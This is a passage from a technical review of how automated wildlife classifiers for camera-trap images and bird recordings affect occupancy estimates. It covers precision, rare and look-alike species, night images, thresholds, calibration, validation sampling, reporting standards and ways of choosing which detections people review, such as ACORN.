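The choice of labels made no practical difference for deer. But a manager using DeepFaune's labels would have believed that rabbits and hares lived across most of the park, when they lived in only about a quarter of it according to the expert labels. The Iberian lynx, an endangered cat, specialises in hunting rabbits, so an error like this could hide a shortage of its prey.

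### Precision matters more than overall accuracy

The volunteers' results help to explain the errors in Doñana. Volunteers recognised fewer of the badgers than either classifier, and fewer of the rabbits and hares than EfficientNet, but their occupancy estimates for these animals were closer to the experts' because a larger share of their labels were correct. The project usually accepted an animal label only after five volunteers had chosen it, which removed most individual mistakes. The standard occupancy model could then allow for the animals they had missed.

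Simulations by Santoro and colleagues support the same conclusion. They created surveys of 200 sites with five replicates each, then added false detections and removed real ones to vary precision and recall from 50% to 100%. Precision affected the error in the occupancy estimates more than 20 times as much as recall did. However, precision in these simulations applies to entries in the site history, and it can differ greatly from precision measured on images.

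Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether unreviewed labels will give the same answer as expert labels, because common species dominate it. The classifier in Gabon got more than a fifth of its labels wrong but still gave good occupancy estimates for three of four species. The classifiers that Lonsinger and colleagues tested had high overall success but did not give good occupancy estimates. A single accuracy figure does not show which species a classifier mislabelled, or at how many sites.

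Even precision does not predict error in every kind of result. Bevan and colleagues found that their classifiers' precision, recall and accuracy were at most weakly related to errors in how strongly occupancy appeared to respond to people or to park protection. This finding need not conflict with the Doñana simulations, which measured error in the occupancy probability itself and scattered the false detections at random. A few false detections can change the estimated response if they all come from one habitat, while many can leave its direction intact if they are spread evenly.

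### Rare species and look-alikes

Agreement on a very common animal is weak evidence that a classifier works well. According to the expert labels, deer occupied 98% of Doñana, which leaves less than one empty site among 35 cameras, so even a poor classifier could hardly have overestimated their occupancy. Rabbits and hares occupied only 24%, which leaves about 27 empty sites where a single false detection could inflate the occupancy estimate.

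Precision also tends to be lower for species that appear in few of the images. The Doñana images included 439 of rabbits or hares and 30,948 with no animal, so a classifier that labeled 1% of the empty images as rabbit or hare would have a precision of at most 59% for that class.

However, rarity alone does not explain which species gave wrong results in the study by Bevan and colleagues. Their Kenyan training set had 549 images of elephants and 543 of Grant's gazelles, yet the classifiers matched the expert result on response to human infrastructure only for elephants. Elephants look unlike any other savannah animal, whereas Grant's gazelle closely resembles Thomson's gazelle, which had ten times as many training images. In the expert data, Grant's gazelle showed no clear response to infrastructure. In many of the machine-labelled datasets, it appeared to favour places closer to people,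 as Thomson's gazelle consistently did in the classifiers' results. The classifiers had apparently confused the two species.

In the Nepalese data, grey langurs, which are monkeys, had only 391 training images, but the classifiers' labels still reliably showed how the langurs responded to park protection. Topi, an antelope in the Kenyan data, had 1,440 images and gave inconsistent results. How distinctive an animal looks can evidently matter more than how many training images it has.

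Unreviewed labels can match the expert result by accident, as happened with sambar, a large deer. Expert labels indicated that sambar were more common inside the national park. The baseline classifier missed this pattern, but some of the deliberately damaged classifiers found it. Those classifiers were worse at recognising sambar, so judging by the final coefficient alone would have favoured a worse classifier. They found the pattern because they labelled a wider range of other species as sambar, and the distribution of those species happened to produce the expected result.

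### Night images

Many mammals are active at night, when camera traps take black-and-white pictures with an infrared flash. In Doñana, the precision of both classifiers fell after dark, mainly because more of the pictures they labelled as empty contained an animal. The developers of DeepForestVision, a classifier for African rainforests, report in The Applied Ecologist's *Turning camera-trap overload into actionable wildlife monitoring in African rainforests* (2026) that it can also miss small, fast animals such as rodents at night. They want people to keep checking rare or high-stakes records.

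The Doñana data cannot show whether darkness caused the poor estimates for rabbits, hares and badgers, because fewer than 1% of the pictures of these animals were taken in daytime, too few to compare the same species in good light. Volunteers working from the same night pictures came within seven percentage points of the expert occupancy estimates, so good estimates were possible even though darkness made the task harder.

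Missed night pictures distort estimates of activity patterns more than those of occupancy. One recognised picture a night is enough for occupancy, but an activity curve needs detections throughout the hours when the animal is active, and losing the night detections shifts the curve towards day. Bevan and colleagues saw this with their weakened classifiers, which mostly overestimated daytime activity.

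### Blank filters and score thresholds

Lonsinger and colleagues used a classifier only to remove the empty pictures, and one person identified the animals in the rest. This reduced the reviewing effort by 97.7% and still led to reliable estimates and conclusions for the three species. A classifier used this way can miss an animal but cannot misidentify one, and the standard occupancy model can account for missed animals.

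The saving depends on how many pictures are blank. In surveys like Thornton's, 60–70% usually are, which leaves tens of thousands of animal pictures for people to identify. Teams with that many left to identify have the strongest reason to want automatic species labels as well.

Raising the score threshold is an easier remedy, but its results are mixed. In Gabon, excluding uncertain labels improved activity patterns and occupancy estimates but not species counts. Lonsinger and colleagues accepted only labels with at least 95% confidence and found no consistent improvement. A threshold works well when wrong labels have low scores, but helps much less when the classifier gives a high score to the wrong label for a similar-looking species.

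Strict thresholds can also remove whole species. Bevan and colleagues discarded every label with a confidence below 70%. As they put more errors into the training data, the classifiers' confidence scores fell and more labels were discarded, until rare species seemed to be absent. In Doñana the threshold may have been too low, since the team ran DeepFaune at 0.25, the lowest setting it allows. A higher threshold might have removed some of the false detections of rabbits and hares, so the estimate of 76% does not show DeepFaune's best possible performance.

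### Direction, ranking and level

Two sets of labels can give the same answer about whether a species prefers cool nights but completely different estimates of how often it is present. In the preprint *Methodological choices influence ecological inference in passive acoustic monitoring*, Piatti, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) showed this for the common pauraque, a nocturnal bird in the nightjar family. They analysed 97,906 one-minute recordings from seven sites in and around the Pantanal wetlands of Brazil. One set of detections came from standard BirdNET and another from a custom classifier they had trained on recordings from the region.

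The researchers applied two thresholds to each classifier, one for the best balance of precision and recall and one for the highest precision. They fitted the same occupancy model to all four sets of detections. "Occupancy" here means the probability that the bird called at a site on a given night, because the researchers were studying how weather and moonlight affect its singing.

In all four models, pauraques called less on warm nights and on humid ones, but the size of the temperature effect varied widely. A rise of one standard deviation in temperature reduced the odds of calling by about 11% with the custom classifier at its balanced threshold and by about 84% with BirdNET at its high-precision threshold. Moonlight had a weaker effect, and only two of the four models showed clear evidence that pauraques called more on bright nights.

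The predicted levels were even further apart. On the coolest nights, at around 13 °C, the predicted probability of calling was above 90% using BirdNET with a threshold of 0.10 and about 20% using the custom classifier with a threshold of 0.95, so the thresholds differed as well as the detectors. In the raw counts, BirdNET reported the bird on 64.5% of nights and the custom classifier on 25.3%.

Accumulated false positives could explain much of that gap. If each of the usual 56 recordings a night had an independent 1% chance of a false detection, 43% of silent nights would have at least one.

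Nobody knows which level was right, because experts had annotated only 1,199 of the recordings. That was enough to measure the classifiers' precision and recall, but not to establish on which nights the birds called. The models with high-precision thresholds fitted their data much better, which is a reason to trust them more, but they could still be wrong. The team trained the custom classifier with BirdNET's software, so the two may share some mistakes, and their agreement on direction is not fully independent evidence.

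A correct average is not enough to rank sites or areas. For wild boar in Doñana, median occupancy was 83% with DeepFaune's labels and 90% with the experts', which seems a tolerable error. But the expert labels showed a strong geographical gradient, with predicted occupancy mostly ranging from 47% to 94% across the park. With DeepFaune's labels, predictions ranged only from 76% to 88%, and the best-fitting model had no gradient. A manager would have learned very little from DeepFaune's labels about which parts of the park had the fewest boar.

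### When a team can leave out the review

A fully automated analysis is reasonable for finding the direction of a strong relationship for a common, distinctive mammal, such as whether it is more likely to occur at higher elevations, and for comparing the number of common species at different cameras. In both cases, errors change the answer only if they are large or concentrated in the wrong places. The case for fully automated analysis of bird sound is weaker, because Cole and colleagues checked a sample of detections and Piatti and colleagues had no complete set of expert labels to compare with.

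The survey should also resemble one in which the classifier has already done well. *Is conservation AI ready?*, a 2026 study of automated identification in Colombia, warns that vegetation, camera placement and the local mix of species can affect performance. It also warns that if an animal is missing from a classifier's list and the software cannot answer "unknown", it may give the animal the name of the most similar species on the list. A team should therefore make sure that the list includes both the study species and the local animals that look or sound like it.

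Estimating an absolute occupancy level requires much more accurate labels, unless the species lives almost everywhere. Suppose that a species occupies 30 of 100 sites, the classifier detects it at all 30, and the team can accept an average estimate of 33 occupied sites. Over a 30-day survey, false detections can then occur at no more than about 4% of the 70 empty sites. If errors are independent, this means that an empty site can have a false detection on only about one in every 700 recording days. Most teams cannot assume that their classifier is this accurate for a rare species or one with a common look-alike, so they need to review detections or use a model that allows for false positives.

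Estimates of animal numbers have less evidence behind them. Anschau, Denman and colleagues (2026) note in *Confidence Thresholds* that ecologists do not yet commonly use automatic identification to estimate density or abundance. A good result for occupancy does not guarantee a good result for abundance, because ten pictures of a herd count the same as one in a daily occupancy record but may not in an abundance estimate.

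Piatti and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis with at least two thresholds and reporting both results. This takes little extra work once the classifier has processed the recordings. If the conclusion changes with the threshold, it is not safe to use without review. It may still be wrong even if both results agree, because a look-alike with high scores will pass both thresholds.

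## Measuring a classifier's errors on local data and setting thresholds

To find out how often a classifier is right in a particular survey, someone has to check a sample of its detections from that survey. This takes about 15 to 30 minutes per species, and the results show which scores to trust. The steps are much the same for sound and photographs, although most published tests used birdsong.

### Why published accuracy does not transfer

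The same classifier is less precise, sometimes much less, where a species calls less often. Suppose one has a recall of 80% and gives one false alarm for every 1,000 clips without the species. A recorder running continuously for 30 days produces 864,000 three-second clips.

| | Species in 2% of clips | Species in 0.02% of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Clips with the species | 17,280 | 173 |
| Correct detections | 13,824 | 138 |
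| False detections | 847 | 864 |
| Precision | 94% | 14% |

The number of false detections barely changes, but where the bird is rare they outnumber the correct ones by six to one.

Background noise and the other species present also differ from place to place. In *A global assessment of BirdNET performance*, average precision ranged from 57% to 71% across continents, and recall from 24% to 52%. Precision for a single species can vary far more. In *Large-scale avian vocalization detection delivers reliable global biodiversity insights*, Sethi, Bick and colleagues (2024) ran BirdNET on 152,376 hours of sound from Norway, Taiwan, Costa Rica and Brazil. Precision for the common sandpiper was 100% in Norway but 7% in Taiwan, and for the Eurasian woodcock it fell from 100% to zero.

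Sethi and colleagues suggest several reasons, including regional dialects, different microphones, background noise and differences between the experts who checked the clips. Rarity may also have contributed. If woodcocks hardly ever call near the Taiwanese recorders, almost every woodcock detection there will be false, even if the classifier recognises the call well.

### Drawing the sample

The team should first run the classifier with the settings it will use in the analysis, because some settings change the scores. BirdNET's "sensitivity" setting changes how uniform the scores are. When Pérez-Granados and colleagues gave precision and recall equal weight, the best threshold for finding individual calls was about 0.1 at a sensitivity of 0.5 or 1.0, but about 0.3 at 1.5. Starting with a low threshold, such as 0.1, lets the team see what it would lose by choosing a higher one.

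The next step is to draw detections of each species at random from every part of the score range, because a simple random sample may contain very few high scores or very few low ones. BirdNET's *Segment Review*, the official guide to checking clips, describes a "balanced" option that spreads the sample across scores. The software can also pick the highest-scoring clips first. This quickly shows whether a species is present, but it makes the classifier look more precise than it is.

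Estimating overall precision from a sample balanced across the score range requires weighting each part of the range by the number of detections it contains in the full output. *Living Together, Singing Together*, a study of three tropical wrens, checked 450 detections per species, apparently 50 from each 0.1-wide score band. Precision was 61% for scores between 0.1 and 0.5, 91% for higher scores, and 78% for the whole sample. But if nine out of ten detections in the full output had scores below 0.5, overall precision would be only 64% (0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 91%).

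The sample should also cover different sites and seasons. If 50 clips come from one night when a similar-sounding bird sang next to the recorder, they mostly show the same mistake. Limiting the number of clips from any one site and day reduces this problem. For camera traps, it makes sense to take one picture from each burst, since the others show the same animal in almost the same position.

### Labelling without seeing the score

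An expert who knows that a clip scored 0.97 may be more likely to report the species in a faint or noisy recording. This would make high scores look more reliable than they are, so the expert should not see the score. BirdNET puts the score at the start of each clip's file name, so someone has to rename the files before the expert gets them. Shuffling the clips also helps, because a list sorted by score reveals roughly what each clip scored.

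Some clips are too short or unclear to identify. Singer, Hagge and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregated time-series features boost species-specific differentiation of true and false positives*, counted these as false. They acknowledge that BirdNET may sometimes recognise a fragment of song that a person cannot identify from three seconds of sound, so this rule may underestimate precision. BirdNET's software can add a second or more of the original recording on each side of the clip to give the expert more context. A third label, "uncertain", lets the team calculate precision twice, once counting those clips as right and once as wrong. If the two results differ widely, a second expert should listen.

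### Turning scores into probabilities

The team can now use the checked clips to calibrate the scores for each species. Wood and Kahl (2024), in *Guidelines for appropriate use of BirdNET scores and other detector outputs*, describe how to do this with logistic regression, which relates the probability P that a detection is correct to its score c:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁c

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of being correct. The intercept β₀ moves the curve up or down, and the slope β₁ determines how quickly the odds rise with the score. Statistical software finds the values that best fit the expert's verdicts, entered as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The score at which a detection has a 90% chance of being correct is then

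c* = (ln(0.9 / 0.1) − β₀) / β₁

Some ecologists put the log-odds of the score, ln(c / (1 − c)), into the equation instead of c. *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* (2026), a study of an African savanna, does this. A balanced sample needs no correction at this stage, because the regression estimates the chance that a detection is correct at each score, which does not depend on how many clips have that score.

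Shackleton, Passos and Macleod, in *Enhancing Avian Sound Recognition Models Detection Precision via Logistic Regression*, used this method for European robins, with a month of recordings from each of three British sites. They started with every detection scoring at least 0.1, calculated a threshold for each site, and checked the detections that passed it. The probabilities for a score of 0.3 and the shares of correct detections kept were calculated from their results.

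| | Liverpool park | Cairngorms woodland | Glasgow suburb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detections at first | 299 | 113 | 1,240 |
| Precision at first | 67% | 82% | 72% |
| Chance that a score of 0.3 is correct | 70% | 96% | 83% |
| Threshold | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Detections kept | 109 | 34 | 346 |
| Precision afterwards | 93% | 100% | 89% |
| Correct detections kept | 51% | 37% | 34% |

For the same species and software, the threshold had to be more than twice as high in Liverpool as in the Cairngorms. Glasgow missed the 90% target by a margin small enough to be due to chance. The software mistook song thrushes, blue tits, rustling and rain in Glasgow for robins, and it scored some of these errors higher than real robins. Raising the threshold would have removed more real robins and still left some of the highest-scoring errors.

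The curve can also shift when a species becomes more or less common. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a detection is correct equal the log-odds that any given clip contains the species, plus a term for how strongly the score indicates the species is present. If robins called a tenth as often in the Liverpool park and nothing else changed, β₀ would fall by about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10). The slope β₁ would stay at 5.73, so the threshold would rise from 0.54 to 0.94.

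### Species with too few clips

The regression needs both right and wrong detections. The savanna study fits a curve for a single species only if at least eight of its clips have been checked and they include both kinds, which is a very low minimum. If every detection in a good-sized sample is right, the team can keep the starting threshold. If every one is wrong, the team should leave the species out of an automated analysis.

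Between these extremes, a rare species may have enough clips to produce a curve but too few to make it reliable. Sajja, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Discrimination*, fitted separate curves to fully labelled recordings from the northeastern United States. About a quarter of the species had fewer than 20 labelled occurrences, and the curves for these species often sloped downwards, as if higher-scoring identifications were less likely to be right. A downward slope usually means there are too few examples, and no one should calculate a threshold from such a curve.

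Data from other species can make these estimates more stable. *A post-processing framework for assessing BirdNET identification accuracy and community composition* (Thompson, Ducey and colleagues, 2024) used mixed models, which can fit a curve for each species while pulling the curves for species with little data towards the average. With the resulting thresholds, the species composition BirdNET gave for northeastern Vermont was similar to that from point counts, in which an observer records birds from a fixed spot.

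Sajja and colleagues also tested whether calibration can work without local labels. They fitted curves for 1,147 species in a worldwide set of annotated recordings, averaged the slopes and intercepts, and applied this single curve to recordings from eastern Australia and the northeastern United States. They measured the average gap between the predicted probability and the share of identifications that were correct. For BirdNET, the gap fell from 28 to 23 percentage points in Australia and from 17 to 8 in the United States. For Perch, it fell from 55 to 32 in Australia and from 61 to 22 in the United States.

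Combining the average curve with BirdNET's estimates of where each species occurs reduced BirdNET's gap to 4 points in Australia and 3 in the United States. Sajja and colleagues warn that this measure can mislead, because a model that always predicted the average, regardless of the sound, would also do well on it. In Australia, the top-ranked species was also correct less often after this step.

A curve from one other place is a riskier substitute. In *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers*, Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues (2025) tested four classifiers, not including BirdNET, on recordings from eight datasets. Fitting one correction to a single dataset and applying it to the others gave mixed results, and in the worst case one classifier's average error in confidence grew from about 1 to 12 percentage points. Separate corrections for each species, based on the first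 ten minutes of labelled local recordings, helped in nearly every case. A curve from elsewhere is therefore a reasonable starting point for a species with little data, but even a small local sample is better evidence.

### Choosing the threshold

A target of 90% can mean that a detection exactly at the threshold has a 90% chance of being correct. Detections with higher scores are then more reliable, so overall precision should exceed 90%. The target can also mean that 90% of all the detections kept are correct, which allows a lower threshold and keeps more detections. Users of BirdNET's function for calculating thresholds have to choose between the two. The first, stricter meaning suits a list in which each record must be reliable individually, and the second suits an analysis that uses only totals.

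The 90% figure is a convention and can be far too low for estimating occupancy. In the earlier example with 30 occupied sites out of 100, a month of recording gave 270 correct detections and a precision of 93%, yet 18 empty sites appeared occupied. Reducing that number to three would require a precision of about 99%.

Pérez-Granados and colleagues found that the best threshold also depends on the question. For individual calls it was between 0.1 and 0.3, but for a list of the species in a set of recordings it was about 0.5. Both figures come from weighting precision and recall equally and averaging over many species, so they are only starting points. *BirdNET can be as good as experts for acoustic bird monitoring*, a study in a European city, recommends about 0.54 for short recordings and a higher threshold when a team pools several weeks of data. A bird that is present for weeks will usually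 produce some high-scoring detections, so a strict threshold is less likely to miss it. The study also recommends dropping species with a single detection and checking those with ten or fewer, although a team looking for rare birds would want to listen to the single detections before discarding them.

### How many clips are enough

If 45 of 50 randomly chosen detections are correct, the estimated precision is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. With 180 correct out of 200, the interval narrows to 85–93%, so halving its width takes about four times as many clips. These intervals assume that the clips are independent. Several clips of the same bird on the same morning add less information than the same number of independent clips.

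Even if all 50 clips are correct, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%. When a sample contains no errors, dividing three by the number of clips gives the approximate upper 95% limit on the error rate. In the example above, an error rate of 6% would mean about 17 false detections alongside the 270 correct ones, enough to make the occupancy estimate unreliable. To show with similar confidence that precision is at least 99%, an expert would have to check about 300 detections and find no mistakes.

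Sethi and colleagues used samples of 50 detections to set thresholds for a large-scale survey. They kept only detections scoring above 0.80, and only species with more than 50 such detections, which reduced the list from 379 species to 136. Experts listened to 50 random detections of each species in each country, which took 20 to 30 minutes per species. The team then tried thresholds from 0.80 to 0.99 and chose the lowest one at which at least 90% of the checked clips were correct.

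| Country | Species checked | Species reaching 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 57 | 43 |
| Taiwan | 51 | 33 |
| Costa Rica | 19 | 19 |
| Brazil | 16 | 14 |

Seven of the 136 species occurred in two countries, making 143 combinations of species and country, and 109 of these reached the target. The checking would have taken between 48 and 72 hours, compared with more than 150,000 hours of sound. Sethi and colleagues could use the reliable detections to follow willow warblers moving north through Norway in spring and to distinguish breeding from wintering birds in Taiwan.

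However, some of the 109 probably fall short of 90%, because the study used the same 50 clips to choose each species' threshold and to measure its precision. If a species had a true precision of 80% at the lowest threshold, there would still be about a 5% chance that 45 or more of its clips were correct. It could also pass at a higher threshold, where fewer clips remained. If only ten remained and nine were correct, the interval would be 60% to 98%. A fresh sample above the chosen threshold, like the one Shackleton and colleagues checked, gives a fairer measure. The study also provides no evidence about the 243 species with 50 or fewer detections, and false positives are likely to be most common for the rare species among them.

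### One threshold or many

Using one threshold for every species is quick, but it treats easy and difficult species alike. Singer and colleagues compared several kinds of threshold in Hainich National Park in Germany. They recorded 30 seconds of sound every ten minutes for 80 days at 60 beech forest sites, and the first version of BirdNET produced nearly 11 million detections. An experienced ornithologist checked up to 225 detections per species, with 25 from each tenth of the score range, which took about 15 minutes per species. Of the 110 species on the list, 61 had at least one correct detection.

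For blackbirds and chaffinches, almost every checked detection was correct whatever its score, so a high threshold would have discarded mostly correct detections. For the grey-headed woodpecker, nearly all of the few correct detections had scores close to the maximum. The table shows how many of the 61 species reached a precision of at least 90% with each method.

| Rule for keeping a detection | Species with at least 90% precision |
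|---|---|
| Score of at least 0.1 for all species | 10% |
| Score of at least 0.5 for all species | 26% |
| Score of at least 0.9 for all species | 48% |
| A cut-off for each species from a simple decision tree | 31% |
| A cut-off for each species from logistic regression | 56% |
| A rule for each species using scores and the pattern of detections over time | 70% |

Setting thresholds by species does not guarantee better precision. The universal threshold of 0.9 gave higher precision than the simple decision tree, probably because the tree picks the score that best separates right from wrong detections rather than one that reaches a given precision. Logistic regression gave higher precision than both, but it could not produce a threshold for 31% of the species. The strict universal threshold had lower recall than the time-based rules.

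The most successful rules used BirdNET's other detections at the same site. Singer and colleagues calculated the number of detections and their average, highest and lowest scores over periods from a few seconds to four days. They reasoned that a detection is more likely to be correct if it is among many high-scoring detections of the same species. For the grey-headed woodpecker, keeping only detections that scored above 0.82 gave a precision of just 64%. Also requiring a detection scoring at least 0.99 at the same site within 12 hours raised precision to 95%.

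This method can wrongly accept a similar-sounding bird that sings all morning, since that bird can also produce many strong detections, and it may miss a migrant that calls once while passing through. Singer and colleagues chose each species' model from 14,365 candidates, apparently judging them on the same checked clips used to fit them, so precision on new recordings would probably be lower. They also did not spread their sample evenly over sites and dates, and they acknowledge that each rule is an average for the whole forest.

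### Estimating the recall lost

Raising the threshold removes some correct detections, and a team should state how many by comparing the number above the new threshold with the number above the starting one. In the robin study, the thresholds discarded about half of the correct detections in Liverpool and nearly two-thirds in Glasgow and the Cairngorms. The Cairngorms threshold was stricter than necessary, since all 34 remaining detections were correct. A lower threshold would have kept more robin detections and could still have averaged 90% precision.

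This comparison leaves out calls that never reached the starting threshold. To measure full recall, someone has to search recordings chosen without regard to the classifier's output and note every call. *Evaluation of an autonomous acoustic surveying technique for grassland bird communities*, a study of 20 species in Nebraska, estimated precision from 60 random detections of each species. It estimated recall for all the species from the same 50 random two-minute recordings, a total of only 100 minutes of listening.

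Random recordings work well for common birds but poorly for rare ones. Finding 50 examples takes about two hours of recordings if a species calls in 2% of clips, but more than 200 hours if it calls in 0.02%. Sethi and colleagues called measuring recall on datasets as large as theirs "intractable" and reported only precision. For a rare species, the team can instead search recordings from times and places where an observer saw or heard it. These recordings are likely to contain more loud and nearby animals than usual, so the measured recall is probably too high.

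Recall can also vary between sites, even with the same threshold. Navine, Denton and colleagues (2024), in *All Thresholds Barred*, studied the Hawaiʻi ʻamakihi, a small native bird, at two sites. The bird was far more common at Puʻu Lāʻau, which had fewer competing sounds, and its calls there were more likely to pass a given threshold. Counting detections would therefore have exaggerated the difference in calling between the two sites. They suggest checking clips separately for different habitats or other conditions that affect the scores.

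### When to validate again

A threshold applies to the conditions in which the team tested it. The results from Norway and Taiwan are a strong reason to repeat the test in a new region, and the robin study suggests that a new habitat in the same country may also justify repeating it. A new season can matter too, because birds switch from songs to short calls, migrants arrive or leave, and insects start making noise. A different recorder, microphone or camera changes the classifier's input.

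A new classifier, or a new version of an existing one, needs its own thresholds because scores from different programs are not on the same scale. BirdNET V3.0 has almost twice as many classes as V2.4 and no longer depends on three-second clips, so there is little reason to expect a score of 0.5 to mean the same thing in both. A long-running project should keep its original recordings so that it can reprocess recordings from every year with the new version and avoid a false trend.

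A small new sample can show whether the old threshold still works. Suppose precision above the threshold was 95% last year and an expert now checks 50 new detections. If 47 are correct, there is no sign of a change, although the sample cannot rule out a modest one. If only 40 are correct, the confidence interval for precision is 67% to 89%, and the team should draw a full sample and fit the curve again.

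### What to publish

Readers can judge a set of machine labels only if they know how the team tested them. In *A protocol for error prevention and quality control in camera trap datasets*, Silva-Rodríguez, Cortés and colleagues (2025) reviewed 147 recent papers and found that only seven (4.8%) reported any measure of quality control. Some of the other teams may have checked their data without mentioning it. The review covered camera trapping in general, including studies in which people identified the animals.

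Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues propose a protocol that begins before classification, with a search for camera malfunctions and for storage and programming errors. One or two people then review the images, with or without help from software. A final quality check determines whether the data are good enough to analyse or need more work. The researchers say the same principles apply to sound recorders.

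A paper that uses machine labels should name the classifier and version and give its settings, including any filter for location or season. It should list the threshold for each species and explain how the team chose it. Counts of right and wrong clips are more useful than a percentage alone, because readers can calculate the uncertainty from them. The paper should also say how the team drew the sample, who labelled it, whether they could see the scores, and how much recall was lost. If the team publishes the checked clips and the detections below the threshold, others can try a different threshold without starting again.

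## Choosing which detections people should review

Validation measures how often a classifier is wrong, but it leaves the wrong labels in the data. Someone has to inspect individual detections to remove them. Few teams have time to inspect every detection, so the errors that remain depend on which ones they check.

### What each way of choosing costs

Reviewing every recording or image can correct false negatives as well as false positives, but it is slow. Haucke and colleagues worked with 1,302 forest recordings that take 217 hours to play once. Hitchcock, Tollington and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Optimizing the Accuracy and Efficiency of Camera Trap Image Analysis* that one person would need about 95 working days to identify the animals in 850,870 pictures from a survey in northwest England.

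Reviewing every detection above a threshold takes less work. The amount of work then depends on how many detections the classifier produces, and many of them may add no information. In a study of Geoffroy's spider monkey, researchers had about 55,000 detections to check and confirmed the animal at 64 sites.

A team can make a random sample of detections as large or as small as it likes. Random sampling is the right choice for measuring error rates but a poor way to find a rare animal.

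Katsis and colleagues compared four ways of choosing clips from the howler monkey survey, in which extensive checking confirmed monkeys at 32 of 58 sites (55%). For each method, they used ten days of dawn recordings and fitted a standard occupancy model to the confirmed detections.

| Clips checked | Number of clips | Sites with a confirmed monkey | Estimated occupancy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
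| The highest-scoring clip from each day | 580 | 21 | 57% (39–73%) |
| Every clip scoring above 0.77 | 759 | 21 | 54% (37–70%) |
| The first clip from each day | 580 | 11 | 51% (27–75%) |
| One random clip from each day | 580 | 5 | 26% (9–54%) |

Checking every clip above the threshold meant reviewing 179 more clips than checking only the best clip from each day, but it didn't confirm monkeys at any additional sites. Both methods missed 11 of the 32 sites where more thorough checking found monkeys. The occupancy model accounted for the missed sites in its total but could not identify them. A team that needs a list of occupied sites would therefore have to review more clips than one that needs only the percentage of sites occupied.

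### Why one confirmed clip is often enough

Classifier-guided listening means checking the highest-scoring clips at each site. It saves time because one confirmed clip proves the species was there. In the earlier example of 100 sites, a month of recording produced 270 correct detections at 30 occupied sites and 21 false ones at 18 empty sites, so reviewing all of them takes 291 checks.

Now suppose the reviewer starts with the highest-scoring clip at each site and moves to the next site once a clip is confirmed. If the top clip at every occupied site is correct, those 30 sites need one check each. The 18 empty sites with false detections need 21 checks in total, because the reviewer has to reject every detection there. After these 51 checks, none of the 18 is still wrongly recorded as occupied. Checking the other 240 correct detections would not change the status of any site.

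Those 240 detections contain information about how easy the species is to detect, which an occupancy model needs. A team that plans to fit one should choose the days first and then check the best clip from each, as Katsis and colleagues did. If the reviewer instead picks the days with the highest scores, the species will seem easier to detect than it is, and the model will underestimate how many occupied sites the survey missed. The team should enter unreviewed days as NA, not 0.

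The number of clips to check per day depends on the classifier. In *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys*, Rhinehart, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026) checked one clip per site per day for the Wood Thrush, at 289 sites over ten days (about 2,900 clips). For the American Woodcock, they checked five per site per day, at 192 sites over 21 days (about 20,000 clips). Checking five clips helps when a similar sound gets the top score and the target species ranks second or third.

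Where one clip per day is enough, it is usually better to spend any extra time reviewing clips from more days. In simulations by Rhinehart and colleagues, the standard occupancy model underestimated occupancy by an average of 10% with two visits per site and 3% with 20. The simulated birds were harder to detect at some sites because their territories were farther from the recorder.

### Why missed animals stay missed

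Threshold review and classifier-guided listening can remove false positives, but they cannot recover an animal that the classifier scored low. A reviewer will probably never hear a faint song that scores 0.05.

The standard occupancy model can allow for these misses as long as the classifier finds the species at each occupied site on some days. Rhinehart and colleagues relied on this for a third bird, the Eastern Whip-poor-will. At the chosen threshold, their classifier had only 35% recall on test recordings but 100% precision, so they used its detections without review.

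The model is less help if the classifier misses the species at the same site every day, perhaps because the bird sings at the edge of the microphone's range or beside a noisy stream. People can then find the bird only by listening to clips chosen without regard to their scores. If it calls in 2% of the clips at a site, about 150 random clips give a 95% chance of hearing it, but if it calls in 0.02%, they would need about 15,000. A team could review random clips from a few of the sites with no confirmed detection to see whether the classifier is missing birds there, but checking every site this way would rarely be practical.

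### Choosing clips that improve the classifier

Some software selects the clips that would most improve the classifier if people labeled them, a method called active learning. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (McEwen, Zhang and Stowell, 2026) reviewed 164 studies of active learning and machine learning for monitoring. Seven reported that active learning needed fewer labels than random sampling, by 64% on average. However, nearly all the evidence comes from simulations that used existing labels, and few if any of the studies counted the labels needed for validation.

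Active learning often selects the clips for which the classifier's predictions are least certain. These also tend to be the hardest for people to identify, so each label can take longer. They are unsuitable for validation because they make the classifier look worse than it is. McEwen and colleagues recommend setting aside part of the experts' time to label a separate, representative sample.

A better classifier does not necessarily improve the current survey's occupancy estimate. For example, the clip that is hardest to classify may come from a site where someone has already confirmed the species, so reviewing it may add little to the estimate.

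### ACORN: choosing clips that improve the estimate

Haucke and colleagues developed a method called ACORN (Active Continuous-Score Occupancy Modeling), which chooses what people review based on how the review would affect the ecological results. It uses the scores of all replicates, including those nobody has reviewed. A replicate is one sound recording or one day at one camera, and its score is the highest that the classifier gave the species in any of its clips or pictures.

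**Turning scores into evidence.** ACORN first fits two bell curves to the scores, one for replicates with the species and one for those without. The labels from reviewed replicates help to position the curves. Suppose a recording has a score that is 20 times as likely if the species is present in the recording as if it is absent. This ratio is a Bayes factor, B. If the site is occupied and the detection probability is p, the odds that the recording contains the species are

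p / (1 − p) × B

With p at 30%, the odds are 0.43 × 20, or 8.6 to 1, which is a probability of 90%. The score also changes the odds that the site is occupied, multiplying them by

(1 − p) + pB

which is 6.7 here. If the site had a 30% chance of being occupied before, it now has a 74% chance. A low score with a B of 0.1 would have reduced the chance to 24%. Once an expert has reviewed the recording, the expert's label replaces the score as evidence about the site.

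ACORN fits the bell curves separately from the occupancy model. An earlier continuous-score model estimated everything together. When scores do not follow bell curves, fitting the occupancy part at the same time can shift the curves to match higher scores at some sites, which distorts the occupancy estimate. Separating the two steps improved results most for birds whose scores in recordings without the bird still differed between occupied and empty sites. In simulations where habitat directly affected the scores, separation gave better estimates of the habitat relationship but worse predictions for individual sites.

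**Choosing what to review.** For each unreviewed replicate, ACORN calculates the expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty that a review would bring:

H(now) − [P(yes) × H(after yes) + P(no) × H(after no)]

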